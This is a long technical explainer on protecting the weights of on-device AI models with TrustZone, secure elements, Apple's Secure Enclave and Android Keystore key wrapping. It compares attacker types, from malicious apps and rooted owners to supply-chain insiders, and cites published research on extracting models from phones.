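# Protecting AI models on phones and edge devices with hardware-backed keys and trusted execution

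## How phones and chips keep secrets from their own operating system

An on-device AI model is a neural network that runs on the user's phone, camera or other device instead of on a remote server. Photo search, live captions and small language models often work this way. Personal data stays on the device, answers come faster, and the feature still works without a connection. The drawback is that the model's maker has to give every customer a copy. Hardware-backed protection is meant to let a device run a model that neither the device's owner nor any malware on it can read. It uses mechanisms that phone makers built to protect other secrets, mainly fingerprints, payment keys and copy-protected films.

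### What a thief would take, and when

Most of a model is a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A neural network turns an input into an answer by multiplying and adding it with these weights. Anyone who has the weights and a description of how the layers connect can run the network anywhere. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI, lists what a shipped model file contains: the structure, the weights, the operations to perform, the shapes of input and output, and extras such as labels or a vocabulary. The files come in a handful of standard formats, so a person who finds one usually knows how to open it.

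*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for protecting language models on phones. According to the paper, Llama-3-8B takes up 8 GB at one byte per weight, while ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory in all. The paper puts the cost of developing such models in the millions of dollars.

A thief has three chances: while the file sits in storage, while it travels to the device, and while the processor is using it.

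Models are easiest to protect in storage. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older count by Sun and colleagues, in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. Encrypting the model file helps, as long as the key is kept somewhere else.

An encrypted connection protects data from other people on the network, but not from the phone that receives it. This is because the connection ends inside an app, and the phone's operating system can read whatever the app receives.

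A model is hardest to protect while it is in use. The processor can't multiply encrypted numbers in any ordinary way, so the plaintext weights (the weights in decrypted form) have to be in memory at some point. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the model used by SafetyCore, a Google component for Android that classifies content on the phone, from storage. According to the paper, encrypting the file or downloading it afresh for every use would not have protected it, because someone with privileged access to the running phone can copy a model as the software loads it.

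"Privileged access" here means control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read every app's memory. Malware can gain this control through a bug, and an owner can gain it by jailbreaking the phone. Anyone who has it can read a decryption key in ordinary memory, just as they can read the weights. So the device needs a place to compute that the operating system can't read, called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

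### Two worlds on one processor

On most phones that place is TrustZone, a feature of the processors that the British company Arm designs. It dates from 2004, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). TrustZone divides the chip into a normal world, which runs Android or another full operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller set of programs. Research papers often call the normal world the REE, for rich execution environment. Both worlds run on the same processor cores, and each core runs one world at a time.

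Arm's developer guide *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains the split in terms of privilege levels, numbered EL0 to EL3. Apps run at EL0 and the kernel at EL1. EL2 is for a hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system and can divide a machine among several operating systems. EL3 holds the secure monitor, a small program that switches a core between worlds. EL0 and EL1 exist in both worlds. EL2 was originally only in the normal world, but Armv8.4-A added an optional secure version. EL3 exists only in the secure world, and one bit in an EL3 register determines which world the lower levels are in.

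Suppose an app wants the secure world to sign a payment.

1. The app calls a library, which writes the request into a shared buffer. The buffer has to lie in normal-world memory, because the normal world can't see any other kind.
2. A driver in the kernel executes a special instruction, the Secure Monitor Call. Apps can't do this themselves, since the instruction doesn't work at EL0.
3. The core jumps to the monitor at EL3. The monitor works out which service the call is for, saves the normal world's register contents, flips the bit and loads the secure world's registers.
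4. The core drops to EL1 on the secure side. The secure operating system there hands the request to the right trusted application, a program running at secure EL0.
5. The answer goes back by the same route.

Step 3 matters because the core has only one copy of most of its registers, and the monitor, not the hardware, must save and restore them. If the monitor does this incorrectly, Android could read values the secure world left in the registers.

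The shared buffer is another weak spot. Any program that controls the normal world can write anything there, so Arm tells developers to treat every request as possibly malicious and check it on the secure side. The normal world's scheduler also typically decides when the secure world runs. An attacker who abuses this control could stop a protected model from answering, but that would not leak its weights.

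### Guarding memory and devices

Switching a core between worlds protects secrets only if normal-world code cannot read secure memory. The core therefore marks each memory access as secure or non-secure, which Arm suggests thinking of as an extra address bit. Normal-world code can make only non-secure accesses, while secure-world code can make both kinds. This lets a trusted application request services from Android through shared memory, but it also lets a compromised secure operating system read all of Android's memory.

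The TrustZone address space controller controls access to main memory (DRAM). It sits between the processor and the memory, holds a list of labelled address ranges, and rejects non-secure accesses to secure ranges. Only secure-world software can edit the list. Arm's TZC-400 controller supports up to nine regions, and Wang and colleagues count eight that can serve as secure memory. Each region must be one unbroken block, but free memory on a running phone soon becomes scattered. Makers therefore usually reserve the secure block when the phone starts, and Android can't use it after that.

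This is why the block tends to be small. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for OP-TEE, a widely used open-source secure operating system, mentions a reference set-up with 32 MB. The 8 GB language model would need about 250 times as much. Chips also contain some secure memory of their own, which is much harder to tap than a separate DRAM chip, but Arm says it is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes.

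Peripherals also need protection. Software controls a fingerprint sensor or an NPU (a neural processing unit, built for neural network arithmetic) by reading and writing special addresses. When a device is labeled "secure", the TrustZone protection controller blocks the normal world from those addresses. Many devices can also fetch data from memory without going through a core, which is called direct memory access, so a device under Android's control could in principle fetch the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the address space controller prevents this by letting only secure devices into secure memory. The interrupt controller sends a secure device's signals to the secure operating system.

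Chips also have a debug port, which engineers use to inspect them during development. Arm describes separate signals to enable debugging in each of the two worlds, so that a phone maker can debug its own Android build without seeing the chip company's secure code. The factory can then permanently disable external debugging by blowing a fuse.

### The software inside

The secure operating system is a small kernel that hosts trusted applications. Examples include OP-TEE and Trusty, which Google's Pixel phones use. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) labels Android itself "untrusted". Android can't reach the protected memory or the fuses that hold device keys, so it relies on the secure world for anything that depends on them. On a typical phone that includes checking the screen-lock code, matching fingerprints, managing keys for apps and decrypting protected video.

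All this depends on the secure side being small enough to get right. The parts that have to be correct are called the trusted computing base. For their language model, Wang and colleagues include the secure operating system, an NPU driver, the program that runs the network, the monitor at EL3 and the hardware.

Arm acknowledges that the secure world now also holds software from several vendors, and that one device may need more than one secure operating system because trusted applications tend to work only with the one they were written for. Arm responded with a secure version of EL2, which lets a manager program create partitions that are isolated from each other. On chips without it, a model's owner has to trust the one secure operating system that came with the phone.

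### From a fused key to a running phone

These controls offer little protection if an attacker can replace the software that sets them up. Secure boot guards against this by having each piece of startup code check the next before running it. The checks have to start from something nobody can change, called the root of trust, which consists of a secret in the chip and fixed code.

The boot ROM is code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. The manufacturer signs each later piece of software with a private key. The matching public key can be kept in ordinary storage because the chip's fuses hold a hash of it, a short fingerprint that reveals whether the key has been replaced. The boot ROM loads the next stage from flash and checks its signature, and that stage checks the one after it.

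Trusted Firmware-A's *Firmware Design*, the manual for the open-source startup code that Arm sponsors, gives the order for 64-bit chips:

1. The first loader runs from ROM and loads the second.
2. The second loader sets up memory and its protections, then loads the monitor, the secure operating system and the normal world's firmware.
3. The monitor takes over at EL3 and starts the secure operating system.
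4. Only then does the normal world run.

The order matters because the memory controller already has its settings before Android executes a single instruction.

A valid signature isn't enough, because older, buggy firmware has one too. A counter that can only go up, often made of more fuses, records the newest version installed, and the startup code refuses anything older. The manufacturer decides what happens after a failed check. Arm suggests that a phone might still start a modified Android but deny it the secure world's services. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a stricter policy: the boot ROM checks the loader, the loader checks the kernel, and a failure leaves the device in a recovery mode until the owner connects it to a computer and restores it.

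A phone can have TrustZone without secure boot. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) examines the PinePhone, a Linux phone whose chip has TrustZone but whose boot ROM can't check signatures. The next boot stage can check them, but the phone doesn't enforce this by default. Anyone who can replace that early software can run their own code in the secure world, with the same hardware isolation that the manufacturer's code would have had.

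The secret half of the root of trust is a random key that the factory writes into each chip's fuses. Because every chip has its own, breaking one phone doesn't open the rest of the range. STMicroelectronics, which makes such chips, advises against using this hardware unique key directly, and recommends deriving a different key for each purpose, so that one leak doesn't expose everything. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* shows how this works in practice:

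- device storage key = HMAC-SHA256(hardware unique key, chip ID ‖ fixed text)
- application key = HMAC-SHA256(device storage key, application ID)

HMAC-SHA256 is a function that combines a key with some text to make a new key, and nobody knows how to reverse it. Each file gets its own random key, which OP-TEE encrypts with the application key, a step called key wrapping. The encrypted files are stored in Android's or Linux's ordinary file system. Another phone can't decrypt copies of them because it derives different keys.

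According to the same manual, chip vendors keep the method for reading the fused key confidential, so OP-TEE's public code uses a constant key until the device maker supplies the missing function. If a product ships without that function, its storage looks encrypted but gives no protection. The default storage also doesn't stop someone from replacing a file with an older copy. To prevent that, OP-TEE needs a special partition of the flash chip with its own counter.

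### Secure elements and the Secure Enclave

TrustZone shares cores, caches, memory chips and a power supply with the software it guards against. This sharing can let information leak through side channels such as timing, power use or the state of a cache. TrustZone also doesn't encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on it from their threat model.

A secure element is a separate tamper-resistant chip with its own processor and storage, so it shares almost nothing with the rest of the phone. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) says that the secure elements behind StrongBox, Android's strictest grade of key storage, must pass an independent security evaluation. A secure element's electrical isolation also helps against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to make it skip a step. However, these chips have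 so little memory that they encrypt most of their keys and store them in the phone's file system. Many phones also lack a secure element. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) cites an estimate that 45% of Android devices had none in 2023.

Apple's Secure Enclave falls in between. It is a separate processor inside the main chip, so it never shares a core with malware on the main cores. It has its own boot ROM and a small operating system that Apple signs. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, it uses the phone's ordinary DRAM, but a hardware engine encrypts everything it writes there under a key that changes at each start, and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. Chips from the A11 on also detect when an attacker restores old memory contents. On A9 and later chips, the enclave creates its device key with its own random number generator, so Apple has no copy. The enclave's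 software can use this key but can't read it. Circuits monitor the voltage and clock and halt the enclave if either leaves the safe range. The enclave had its own neural processor up to the A13, but since the A14 it has shared the main one, using a secure mode that wipes the state at every handover.

| | TrustZone | Secure element | Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Same cores as the main system, which switch between worlds | Separate chip | Separate processor on the main chip |
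| Memory | Reserved part of DRAM, unencrypted | Its own, very small | Reserved part of DRAM, encrypted and tamper-checked |
| Speed | Main cores; 0.42 s to encrypt 1 MiB through Android's key service | 15.43 s for the same job | Own processor at a lower clock speed |
| Resistance to physical attack | Weak | Strongest | Between the two |

Blessing and colleagues measured both timings on a Pixel 8, where ordinary software took 0.02 s for the same test. At the secure element's rate, decrypting an 8 GB model would take about 35 hours. The TrustZone figure overstates how long decryption takes, because it includes the trip through Android's key service. Wang and colleagues, decrypting inside the secure world on a development board, reported 0.9 s for the whole 8 GB. A secure element can still encrypt another key quickly. The Pixel's took about an eightieth of a second to encrypt 256 bits, a typical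 key length. The chip that is hardest to break into can therefore protect the model's key, but something faster has to decrypt the weights.

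## Deciding who the model must be protected from

A secure chip can't keep a secret from everybody. Arm's *Building a Secure System using TrustZone Technology* (2009) advised designers to specify that attack A on asset B should take at least a certain number of days and dollars, rather than call a protection impossible to bypass. The right numbers depend on who is attacking. A model on a phone has five plausible attackers, described here from weakest to strongest.

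### Five attackers

The weakest attacker is a malicious app. Android runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from accessing another app's memory or private folder. A model downloaded into an app's private folder is safe from other apps without a TEE, as long as the sandbox is not breached. A model packaged in the app's installation file is not safe. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), a description of Android's security rules by Google engineers, treats everything in that file as public because a developer who publishes it has implicitly agreed to let others read it.

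TEEs are mainly meant to stop malware that has escaped the sandbox and taken control of the kernel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *FlexServe* design uses a hypervisor to protect language models on phones, expect kernels to be compromised because Linux, which Android runs on, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 recorded vulnerabilities.

An owner who roots the phone (takes the highest privileges in its operating system), sometimes with the manufacturer's permission, gains much the same control as malware running the kernel. *Not To Be Trusted*, a write-up of a December 2025 conference talk, describes how researchers unlocked a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S. They opened a developer account, registered the phone using a SIM card and waited a week. A TEE should protect the model here too, since the memory controller enforces the same restrictions whether malware or the owner controls the kernel.

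A device owner with laboratory equipment can attack the chip itself. Arm distinguishes cheap hardware attacks, which use debug ports and probes on the circuit board, from laboratory attacks with electron microscopes and lasers. It says a well-designed TrustZone system can counter many of the cheap attacks. Laboratory attacks are outside TrustZone's scope, and Arm suggests adding a smartcard chip for assets that need protection from them. Such a chip would protect a model's key but not the running network.

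A supply-chain insider, such as an engineer at the phone maker or the chip company, might already have access to signing keys or confidential designs. Arm says that bribing such a person is usually cheaper and faster than reverse engineering silicon. A TEE offers little protection here, because anyone who can sign secure-world software can replace the code that guards the weights. Not every supply-chain attack reaches the secure world, however. *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries* (Townsend, 2026) reports on Midnight Mimosa, malware that Bitdefender found preinstalled on cheap phones. If preinstalled malware runs only in Android, the secure world should stop it like any other malware.

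### From an ordinary app to root

On 31 August 2026, Lukas Maar, a researcher at the security company Calif, showed that a malicious app could gain control of the whole operating system on many of the newest expensive phones. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes a single strategy that he carried out once each for Samsung, Xiaomi, and the group of brands that includes Oppo, OnePlus and Realme.

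The strategy targets code that phone makers add to Android, because a maker's additions run on many of its models, whatever chip is inside. Bugs in the shared Linux kernel affect every brand, but those left after years of auditing tend to be weak and to need exploits adjusted for each phone. Bugs in a chip's drivers are stronger, but they only affect phones with that chip.

In each case Maar looked for a driver that kept a reference to a page of physical memory after the kernel had freed it. Once the kernel reuses the page, an attacker can read or change its new contents. Where the sandbox blocked ordinary apps from the driver, Maar first escaped the sandbox through another flaw in the maker's software.

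According to Calif's announcement, *oempocalypse now*, the exploits worked on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, a Galaxy S26, a Xiaomi 17, an Oppo Find X9 Ultra and a OnePlus Ace 6 Ultra. All five ran the makers' standard July 2026 firmware with locked bootloaders, so the startup checks were still in force. According to Maar, the exploits cover all Samsung flagships from at least the Galaxy S23 to the S26 and a large share of Xiaomi's mid-range and flagship phones.

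SecurityLab.ru's *Root из ничего* (2026) notes that Google's Pixel phones fall outside the scheme because they carry little extra code of this kind, and that Maar had not released a working exploit. Samsung's September update fixed two flaws he had found, though he had not disclosed how they related to his Samsung attack. In the same month, The Hacker News' *Unpatched OnePlus Flaws Let Installed Android Apps Gain Root Without Permissions* (2026) reported two more flaws, found by others, with the same result and no known use by criminals.

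### What root does not give

An attacker with root controls the normal world and can read any model that an app stores or decrypts there. Root alone does not give access to the secure world. Only the monitor at EL3 can switch a core into it, so the memory controller still rejects the attacker's attempts to read secure memory. The attacks Maar describes end at root, and he does not claim to have entered the secure world.

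An attacker with root can still send requests to the secure world. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that a compromised kernel can't read a key held in secure hardware, but may be able to have the hardware use the key on its behalf. Hiding the key is therefore not enough if an app has the secure world decrypt its model's weights and then runs the network in Android. The attacker can make the same request or copy the decrypted weights.

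Root also helps an attacker look for flaws in the secure world. *Not To Be Trusted* describes an attack on a Redmi phone that started with root and still needed more bugs. The phone accepted an outdated trusted application with a known flaw, because nothing checked that it was the newest version. Once the attacker controlled that application, they could use it to request access to any physical memory, including the monitor's. They eventually took full control of the secure world and obtained the device key for protected video. A model in that secure world would have been just as exposed.

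### When the owner is the attacker

Phone security mostly protects the owner's data from other people. Mayrhofer and colleagues list the people who might get physical access to a phone: someone within radio range, a border official with a switched-off phone, a thief with a locked phone, and another authorised user, such as an abusive partner, with an unlocked one. Model protection instead defends a company's data from the phone's owner, who isn't on that list.

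Android gives app developers some protection from users. Its basic rule is that the user, the developer and the platform must all agree to an action, and each app controls its own private files. However, Mayrhofer and colleagues treat a rooted phone as noncompliant with Android's specification, so the rule does not apply to owners who have rooted their phones.

Several strong protections for personal data also lose their value:

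- Android can refuse to use a key until someone enters the PIN or presses a physical button. A thief doesn't know the PIN, and malware can't press the button. The owner can do both.
- Unlocking the bootloader on Pixels and many other phones erases the user's data. This stops a thief from unlocking a stolen phone to read its contents. The owner can let the phone erase itself and then download the model again, unless the model's server refuses to send it to an unlocked phone.
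- On some phones, new software for the security chip wipes the encryption secrets unless someone supplies the PIN. Even an insider with the maker's signing keys then can't read a stranger's data. But an insider who wants a model can use their own phone, and they know its PIN.

The state of the phone also depends on who is attacking it. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), an overview of the products that police use to open phones, a separate secure element is the most important factor in whether a switched-off phone can resist them. It gives the attacker a second chip to break, whereas on a phone without one, breaking the TEE is enough to get past the PIN's protection. An owner never faces that problem, because their phone is on and unlocked and will run the model whenever they ask.

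The owner also has time and a free choice of phone. A thief has to work with whatever they stole, but someone after a model can buy the supported phone with the worst security record, leave it without updates and wait for a researcher to publish a flaw. In 2009 Arm described the typical attacking owner as motivated but unskilled, following instructions that an expert had put online. An expert who extracts a model can instead put the weights online, so others can get the model without repeating the attack.

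### What two published threat models cover

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a design is supposed to stop. Wang and colleagues, who designed TZ-LLM, name "a curious user" in their introduction as someone who might steal a model. Wu and colleagues set out to stop an attacker with kernel privileges. The table compares the protections claimed for each design.

| Attacker | Wang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
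|---|---|---|
| Malicious app | Covered | Covered |
| Malware with kernel control | Covered | Covered |
| Owner who roots the phone | Covered | Covered if the phone started with an unmodified kernel |
| Owner with laboratory equipment | Excluded | Excluded |
| Insider who can change secure-world software | Not covered | Not covered |

In the third row, Wu and colleagues assume that the kernel is benign when the phone starts, that secure boot protects it, and that an attacker takes it over only later. This fits Maar's attacks well, but not an owner who unlocks the bootloader and installs their own kernel. The design might still protect the model from that owner, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover this case. Wang and colleagues instead treat the whole normal world as hostile from the start.

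Both papers exclude physical attacks and side channels. Wang and colleagues argue that future hardware can deal with physical attacks on memory, and that other techniques can be added against side channels. These exclusions are reasonable for a research paper, but they leave a gap for anyone shipping a model today. A curious user who has the phone can open it and attach a probe to the memory lines, or measure its power use for as long as they like. A defense that treats the user as an attacker but excludes physical attacks only protects against a user who attacks through software.

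Flaws in the secure world are another gap. Wang and colleagues sensibly do not trust other trusted applications, but they rely on the secure operating system to keep those applications away from the model, and that separation failed on the Redmi.

A design that protects the model's weights can still expose the user's conversation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if a normal-world app sends the prompt, an attacker with kernel control can read both the prompt and the answer.

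### One phone out of ten million

A model's maker has to worry about every phone that holds a copy. Suppose there are N phones, and each has a probability q of being broken. One phone survives with probability 1 − q. If the breaks are independent, all N survive with probability (1 − q)^N, so:

probability that at least one is broken = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million and N is ten million, the chance that at least one phone is broken is about 99.995%, and the expected number of broken phones, qN, is ten. For small q, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−qN), which depends only on the product qN. Reducing the risk to 1% across ten million phones would require a q of about one in a billion.

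For personal data, the same figures are fairly reassuring. About ten people lose their data, and the other 9,999,990 lose nothing, because each phone holds different secrets. A shared model is the same on every phone, so an attacker who breaks into any one of them gets the whole model.

This also weakens Arm's defense against laboratory attacks, which is to give each device its own secret. That works well for payment keys. But if the secret unlocks a model, an attacker who extracts it from one phone gets the same weights that every other phone has, so it no longer matters that the files on those phones stay encrypted.

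Attacks on different phones are not independent, because phones share so much software that breaking one makes others more likely to break. SecurityWeek's *Eight-Year-Old Samsung KNOX Flaw Exposed Millions of Galaxy Devices to Kernel Attacks* describes a single kernel flaw that affected nearly all Samsung phones from the Galaxy S9 to the S25. Maar looked for bugs of this kind because he wanted an attack that would work on as many phones as possible with little adjustment.

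In the extreme case, one flaw opens all ten million phones or none of them. The chance that at least one breaks is then the chance that somebody finds and uses the flaw. This could be well below 99.995%, but after the discoveries of 2026, an estimate of one in a million for gaining root would be hard to defend. Breaking the secure world is harder, and nobody has a good estimate of how much harder. A shared flaw could raise the number of victims among users from an expected ten to millions, although an attacker would still have to get malware onto each phone. It changes less for the model's maker, who loses the model when the first phone breaks, whether or not the flaw is shared.

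The phones in a real fleet also differ in how hard they are to break, and the attacker chooses which one to buy. The chance of losing the model is at least as high as the chance of a break on the easiest phone, whether or not the breaks are independent. If a model's supported devices included the Redmi that the researchers broke, the security of the other phones would make little difference.

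## Tying the model's decryption key to one device

Someone who wants a model will usually try the easiest method first: copying the file off a phone and opening it on a computer. Encryption prevents this if only that phone's secure hardware can recover the key. The standard arrangement, envelope encryption, uses two keys. A model key encrypts the model file. It is symmetric (the same key encrypts and decrypts) because symmetric ciphers are fast. A device key, which never leaves the phone's secure hardware, encrypts, or "wraps", the model key.

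The device key is normally a pair. Anyone can encrypt with the public half, but only the private half can decrypt. This lets the developer's server wrap a model key for a phone without having that phone's secret. For a model M, a model key K, and a phone i with public key Pᵢ and private key Sᵢ:

- encrypted model: C = Encrypt(K, M)
- wrapped key: Wᵢ = Wrap(Pᵢ, K)
- recovery on the phone: K = Unwrap(Sᵢ, Wᵢ), then M = Decrypt(K, C)

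C may be gigabytes long and can be the same on every phone. Wᵢ is a few hundred bytes long and works on only one phone.

### Android's key service

Android apps create and use such keys through a system service called Android Keystore. According to the Android Open Source Project, an app's request goes to a background process called the keystore daemon, then to a service that the phone maker supplies, and finally to KeyMint, a trusted application that usually runs in TrustZone's secure world. Only KeyMint handles the raw key. It returns each new key as an encrypted "key blob", which the daemon can store but not decrypt.

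Keystore normally lets only the app that created a key use it. Android enforces this rule, so it is only as secure as the operating system, as Google acknowledges in its paper on digital credentials. Limits on what a key may do, such as allowing it only to decrypt, are stronger. An app sets them when it creates the key, and nobody can change them later. According to Google's *Android Keystore system*, a guide for developers, the secure hardware normally enforces these limits. The hardware usually can't enforce an expiry date, because it has no secure clock of its own, so a developer who wants to rent out a model for a month can't rely on the device key to stop working.

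StrongBox is a second copy of KeyMint that runs in a secure element or a similarly isolated processor. An app has to ask for it, and most phones don't offer it. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) analysed Keystore results from about 600 million devices in spring 2024 and found StrongBox on 8.7% of devices with at least 12 GB of memory, 7.2% of mid-range devices and 0.2% of the cheapest. An estimated 45% of Android devices have a secure element, so some phones may contain such a chip without offering it to apps through StrongBox. Among devices without StrongBox, more than 92% in every price tier could keep keys in a TEE.

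Blessing and colleagues point out that Keystore falls back to ordinary software without raising an error when a phone has no suitable hardware. An app therefore needs to check a key's security level after creating the key.

### A 2 GB model from server to memory

Suppose a developer wants to ship a 2 GB model inside an ordinary Android app.

1. The developer's server generates a random 256-bit model key and encrypts the model with AES-GCM, a cipher mode that also reveals tampering. The model key and the plaintext weights exist only on the developer's machines.
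2. When the app first starts, it asks Keystore for an RSA-2048 key pair that may only decrypt. KeyMint creates the pair in the secure world and gives the app the public key. Android stores the private key as an encrypted blob. The phone doesn't have the model key or any weights yet.
3. The app sends the public key to the server. The server should demand key attestation, a signed statement that the private key is in secure hardware. Otherwise an attacker could send a public key made on a laptop.
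4. The server wraps the model key, which produces 256 bytes. The phone downloads these along with the encrypted model and saves both in the app's private folder. The model key and the weights are now on the phone, but only in encrypted form.
5. When the user opens the feature, the app passes the 256 bytes to Keystore. KeyMint unwraps the model key and returns it to the app. The private key is still in the secure world, but the model key is now in the app's ordinary memory.
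6. The app decrypts the file and loads the network. The plaintext weights are now in normal-world memory too.

The app can erase the model key after step 6. It can't erase the weights, because it needs them for every answer.

Since Android 9, the server has been able to send the model key in a format that KeyMint imports directly, so the key never appears in Android's memory as plaintext. The app then has to pass the whole model through Keystore, which is slow, and Keystore returns the decrypted weights to the app, where they are unprotected.

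### Why the secure chip handles only the small key

Blessing and colleagues ran their 1 MiB encryption test on a Galaxy S24 as well as the Pixel 8. The last column scales the results for both phones up to 2 GB, assuming decryption takes as long as encryption.

| Where the cipher runs | Phone | 1 MiB | Estimate for 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Pixel 8 | 0.02 s | 38 seconds |
| TEE | Galaxy S24 | 0.06 s | 2 minutes |
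| TEE | Pixel 8 | 0.42 s | 13 minutes |
| StrongBox | Pixel 8 | 15.43 s | 8 hours |
| StrongBox | Galaxy S24 | 26.39 s | 14 hours |

The estimate for the Pixel's TEE is probably too low. The TEE took 13.1 s to encrypt 16 MiB, almost twice as long per MiB as in the estimate. At that rate, 2 GB would take 26 minutes. The software estimate is probably too high, because the benchmark used Android's Java interface.

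A wrapped key is small, so the chip's speed hardly matters. Unwrapping uses a private key, as does signing. The Pixel's StrongBox took 0.15 s to sign 0.01 MiB with an elliptic-curve key. Creating an RSA-2048 key pair took 9.22 s in StrongBox and 1.93 s in the TEE, but the app does this only once.

StrongBox supports only RSA-2048, AES with 128-bit or 256-bit keys, HMAC-SHA256, the older Triple DES, and signing and key agreement on the P-256 elliptic curve. A server can wrap a model key using either RSA or key agreement. In the data that Moghimi and colleagues collected, RSA decryption with OAEP, a standard padding method, failed about 0.003% of the time, although they tested only 1,024-bit keys. Key agreement failed 31% of the time, or 15% after they excluded groups of devices with unusually high error rates. Android added key agreement only in version 12 and the data went back to Android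 6, so missing support may explain many of the failures. RSA is the safer choice for an app that has to run on many kinds of phone.

### Keys in Apple's Secure Enclave

According to Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave*, an app that uses Apple's Security framework can keep only P-256 keys in the enclave. The enclave has to create them itself, and there is no way to move a plaintext key in or out.

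An elliptic-curve key can't encrypt a model key directly, so the server and the enclave first agree on a shared secret. Let G be a fixed public point on the curve, d the enclave's private key and D = dG its public key. The server picks a random number e and sends the phone E = eG. The server computes eD, and the enclave computes dE. Both equal edG, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees D and E, but nobody knows a practical way to compute edG from them with today's computers. The server hashes the secret to make an AES key, encrypts the model key with it and discards e.

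Unwrapping the model key this way leaves it in the app's ordinary memory, as in the Android app after step 5. Keeping the private key in Apple's ordinary keychain would be worse. Apple warns that an app has to copy a keychain key into memory in plaintext to use it, and an attacker who obtained that copy could unwrap the model key on any computer.

### One model key or ten million

A developer can encrypt every release with the same model key, use a new key for each app version, or give each phone its own key. The three options compare as follows for ten million phones and a 2 GB model.

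| | One key for everything | One key per version | One key per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to encrypt for each release | 1 | 1 | 10 million |
| Caching | Any download server can store the file | Any download server can store the file | No two phones can share a file |
| What one leaked key opens | Every release | One release | One phone's copy |

The phones download 20 petabytes in total either way. With a shared file, download servers around the world can each keep one copy and send it to every phone nearby, whereas a key per device requires the developer to encrypt a separate copy for each phone, 20 petabytes in all. Wrapping a shared model key for each phone produces only 2.56 GB of wrapped keys (ten million at 256 bytes each), not much more than one copy of the model.

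Giving each device its own model key also protects less than it appears to in the table, because every key decrypts the same weights. The main benefit is that a published key could be traced to the phone it came from.

The best compromise is usually to encrypt each model version with a new key and wrap that key separately for each phone. A leaked key then can't decrypt the next release, and the server can refuse to wrap the next key for a phone that looks compromised. Changing the key helps less if the new model differs only slightly from the stolen one.

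In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of Android apps, researchers extracted decrypted models from 18 apps. The leaks affected 347 apps in total, including others that used the same models with the same protection. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) explains that an attacker can also use what they learn from an exposed copy to craft inputs that fool the model on other devices.

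Wrapping the model key also achieves nothing if the developer leaves an unwrapped copy elsewhere. Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Trust Is Insecure*, examined 241 open-source projects that use TEEs, 28 of them to protect AI models. They found insecure practices, such as secrets written directly into the code, in 61 of the 241. Some model sellers in *Mind Your Weight(s)* checked an app's licence before decrypting the model, but app developers shipped the licence file unprotected, so anyone could copy it.

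### Returning to older software

Updates fix flaws that expose keys, so an attacker may want to put an old version back. Android's defence is version binding, which the Android Open Source Project's *Version binding* describes. When KeyMint creates a key, it adds the phone's Android version and security patch level to the blob. At each start, the startup code reads the current values from software it has verified and passes them to KeyMint before Android runs. KeyMint then compares the key's patch level k with the phone's level s:

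- If k = s, the key works.
- If k < s, KeyMint rejects the key until Keystore has it upgraded to level s.
- If k > s, KeyMint rejects the key and won't upgrade it.

Suppose a phone creates its device key in March 2026 and later installs the September update. The key's patch level rises from 202603 to 202609. If the owner then reinstalls the March software to exploit a flaw that has since been fixed, the device key stops working and the phone can't unwrap the model key.

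This protection has a gap because an upgrade produces a new blob without invalidating the old one, which could in theory work again after a downgrade. Keystore generally deletes the old blob soon afterwards, but an owner with root might have saved a copy. To stop that copy from working, the secure hardware has to make deletion permanent, which Android calls rollback resistance.

Version binding also doesn't affect an owner who never updates, because the two levels still match. An owner who has downgraded can create a new device key and request the model again, and only the server can refuse. Version binding probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on the Redmi phone either, because the researchers loaded an outdated trusted application, whereas KeyMint compares the versions of Android's own components.

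### Where the protection ends

An attacker with root may be able to use a non-exportable device key on the phone, but can't copy it to another machine. However, once KeyMint has unwrapped the model key for an ordinary app, the model key and the plaintext weights are both in normal-world memory, where anyone who controls the kernel can read them.

| Attacker | Device key | Model key and weights |
|---|---|---|
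| Someone who copies the encrypted files to another device | Safe | Safe |
| Malicious app | Safe | Safe while the sandbox holds |
| Malware with kernel control | Usable on the phone, but not copyable | Exposed |
| Owner who roots the phone | Usable on the phone, but not copyable | Exposed |
| Owner with laboratory equipment | At risk in a TEE, much safer in StrongBox | Exposed, since root is enough |
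| Insider who can change secure-world software | At risk in a TEE | Exposed |

*Mind Your Weight(s)* tested apps that encrypted their models, using the researchers' own phones and standard tools for inspecting running software. The researchers managed to trigger the AI features of 29 apps and extracted models from 18 of them. In most cases they captured the model just before the app released the memory that held it. A hardware-backed device key would not have prevented this, because the app had already decrypted the model.

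Later results are mixed. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried the same method in a small pilot study, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps used decryption functions that the tool didn't recognise, and some extracted files lacked information needed to run them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, also reports that extraction from memory often fails on real apps, but it describes another tool, DeMistify, that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. The failures are weak evidence that a valuable model is safe, because these tools have to work automatically on many apps, while a thief can spend weeks on one.

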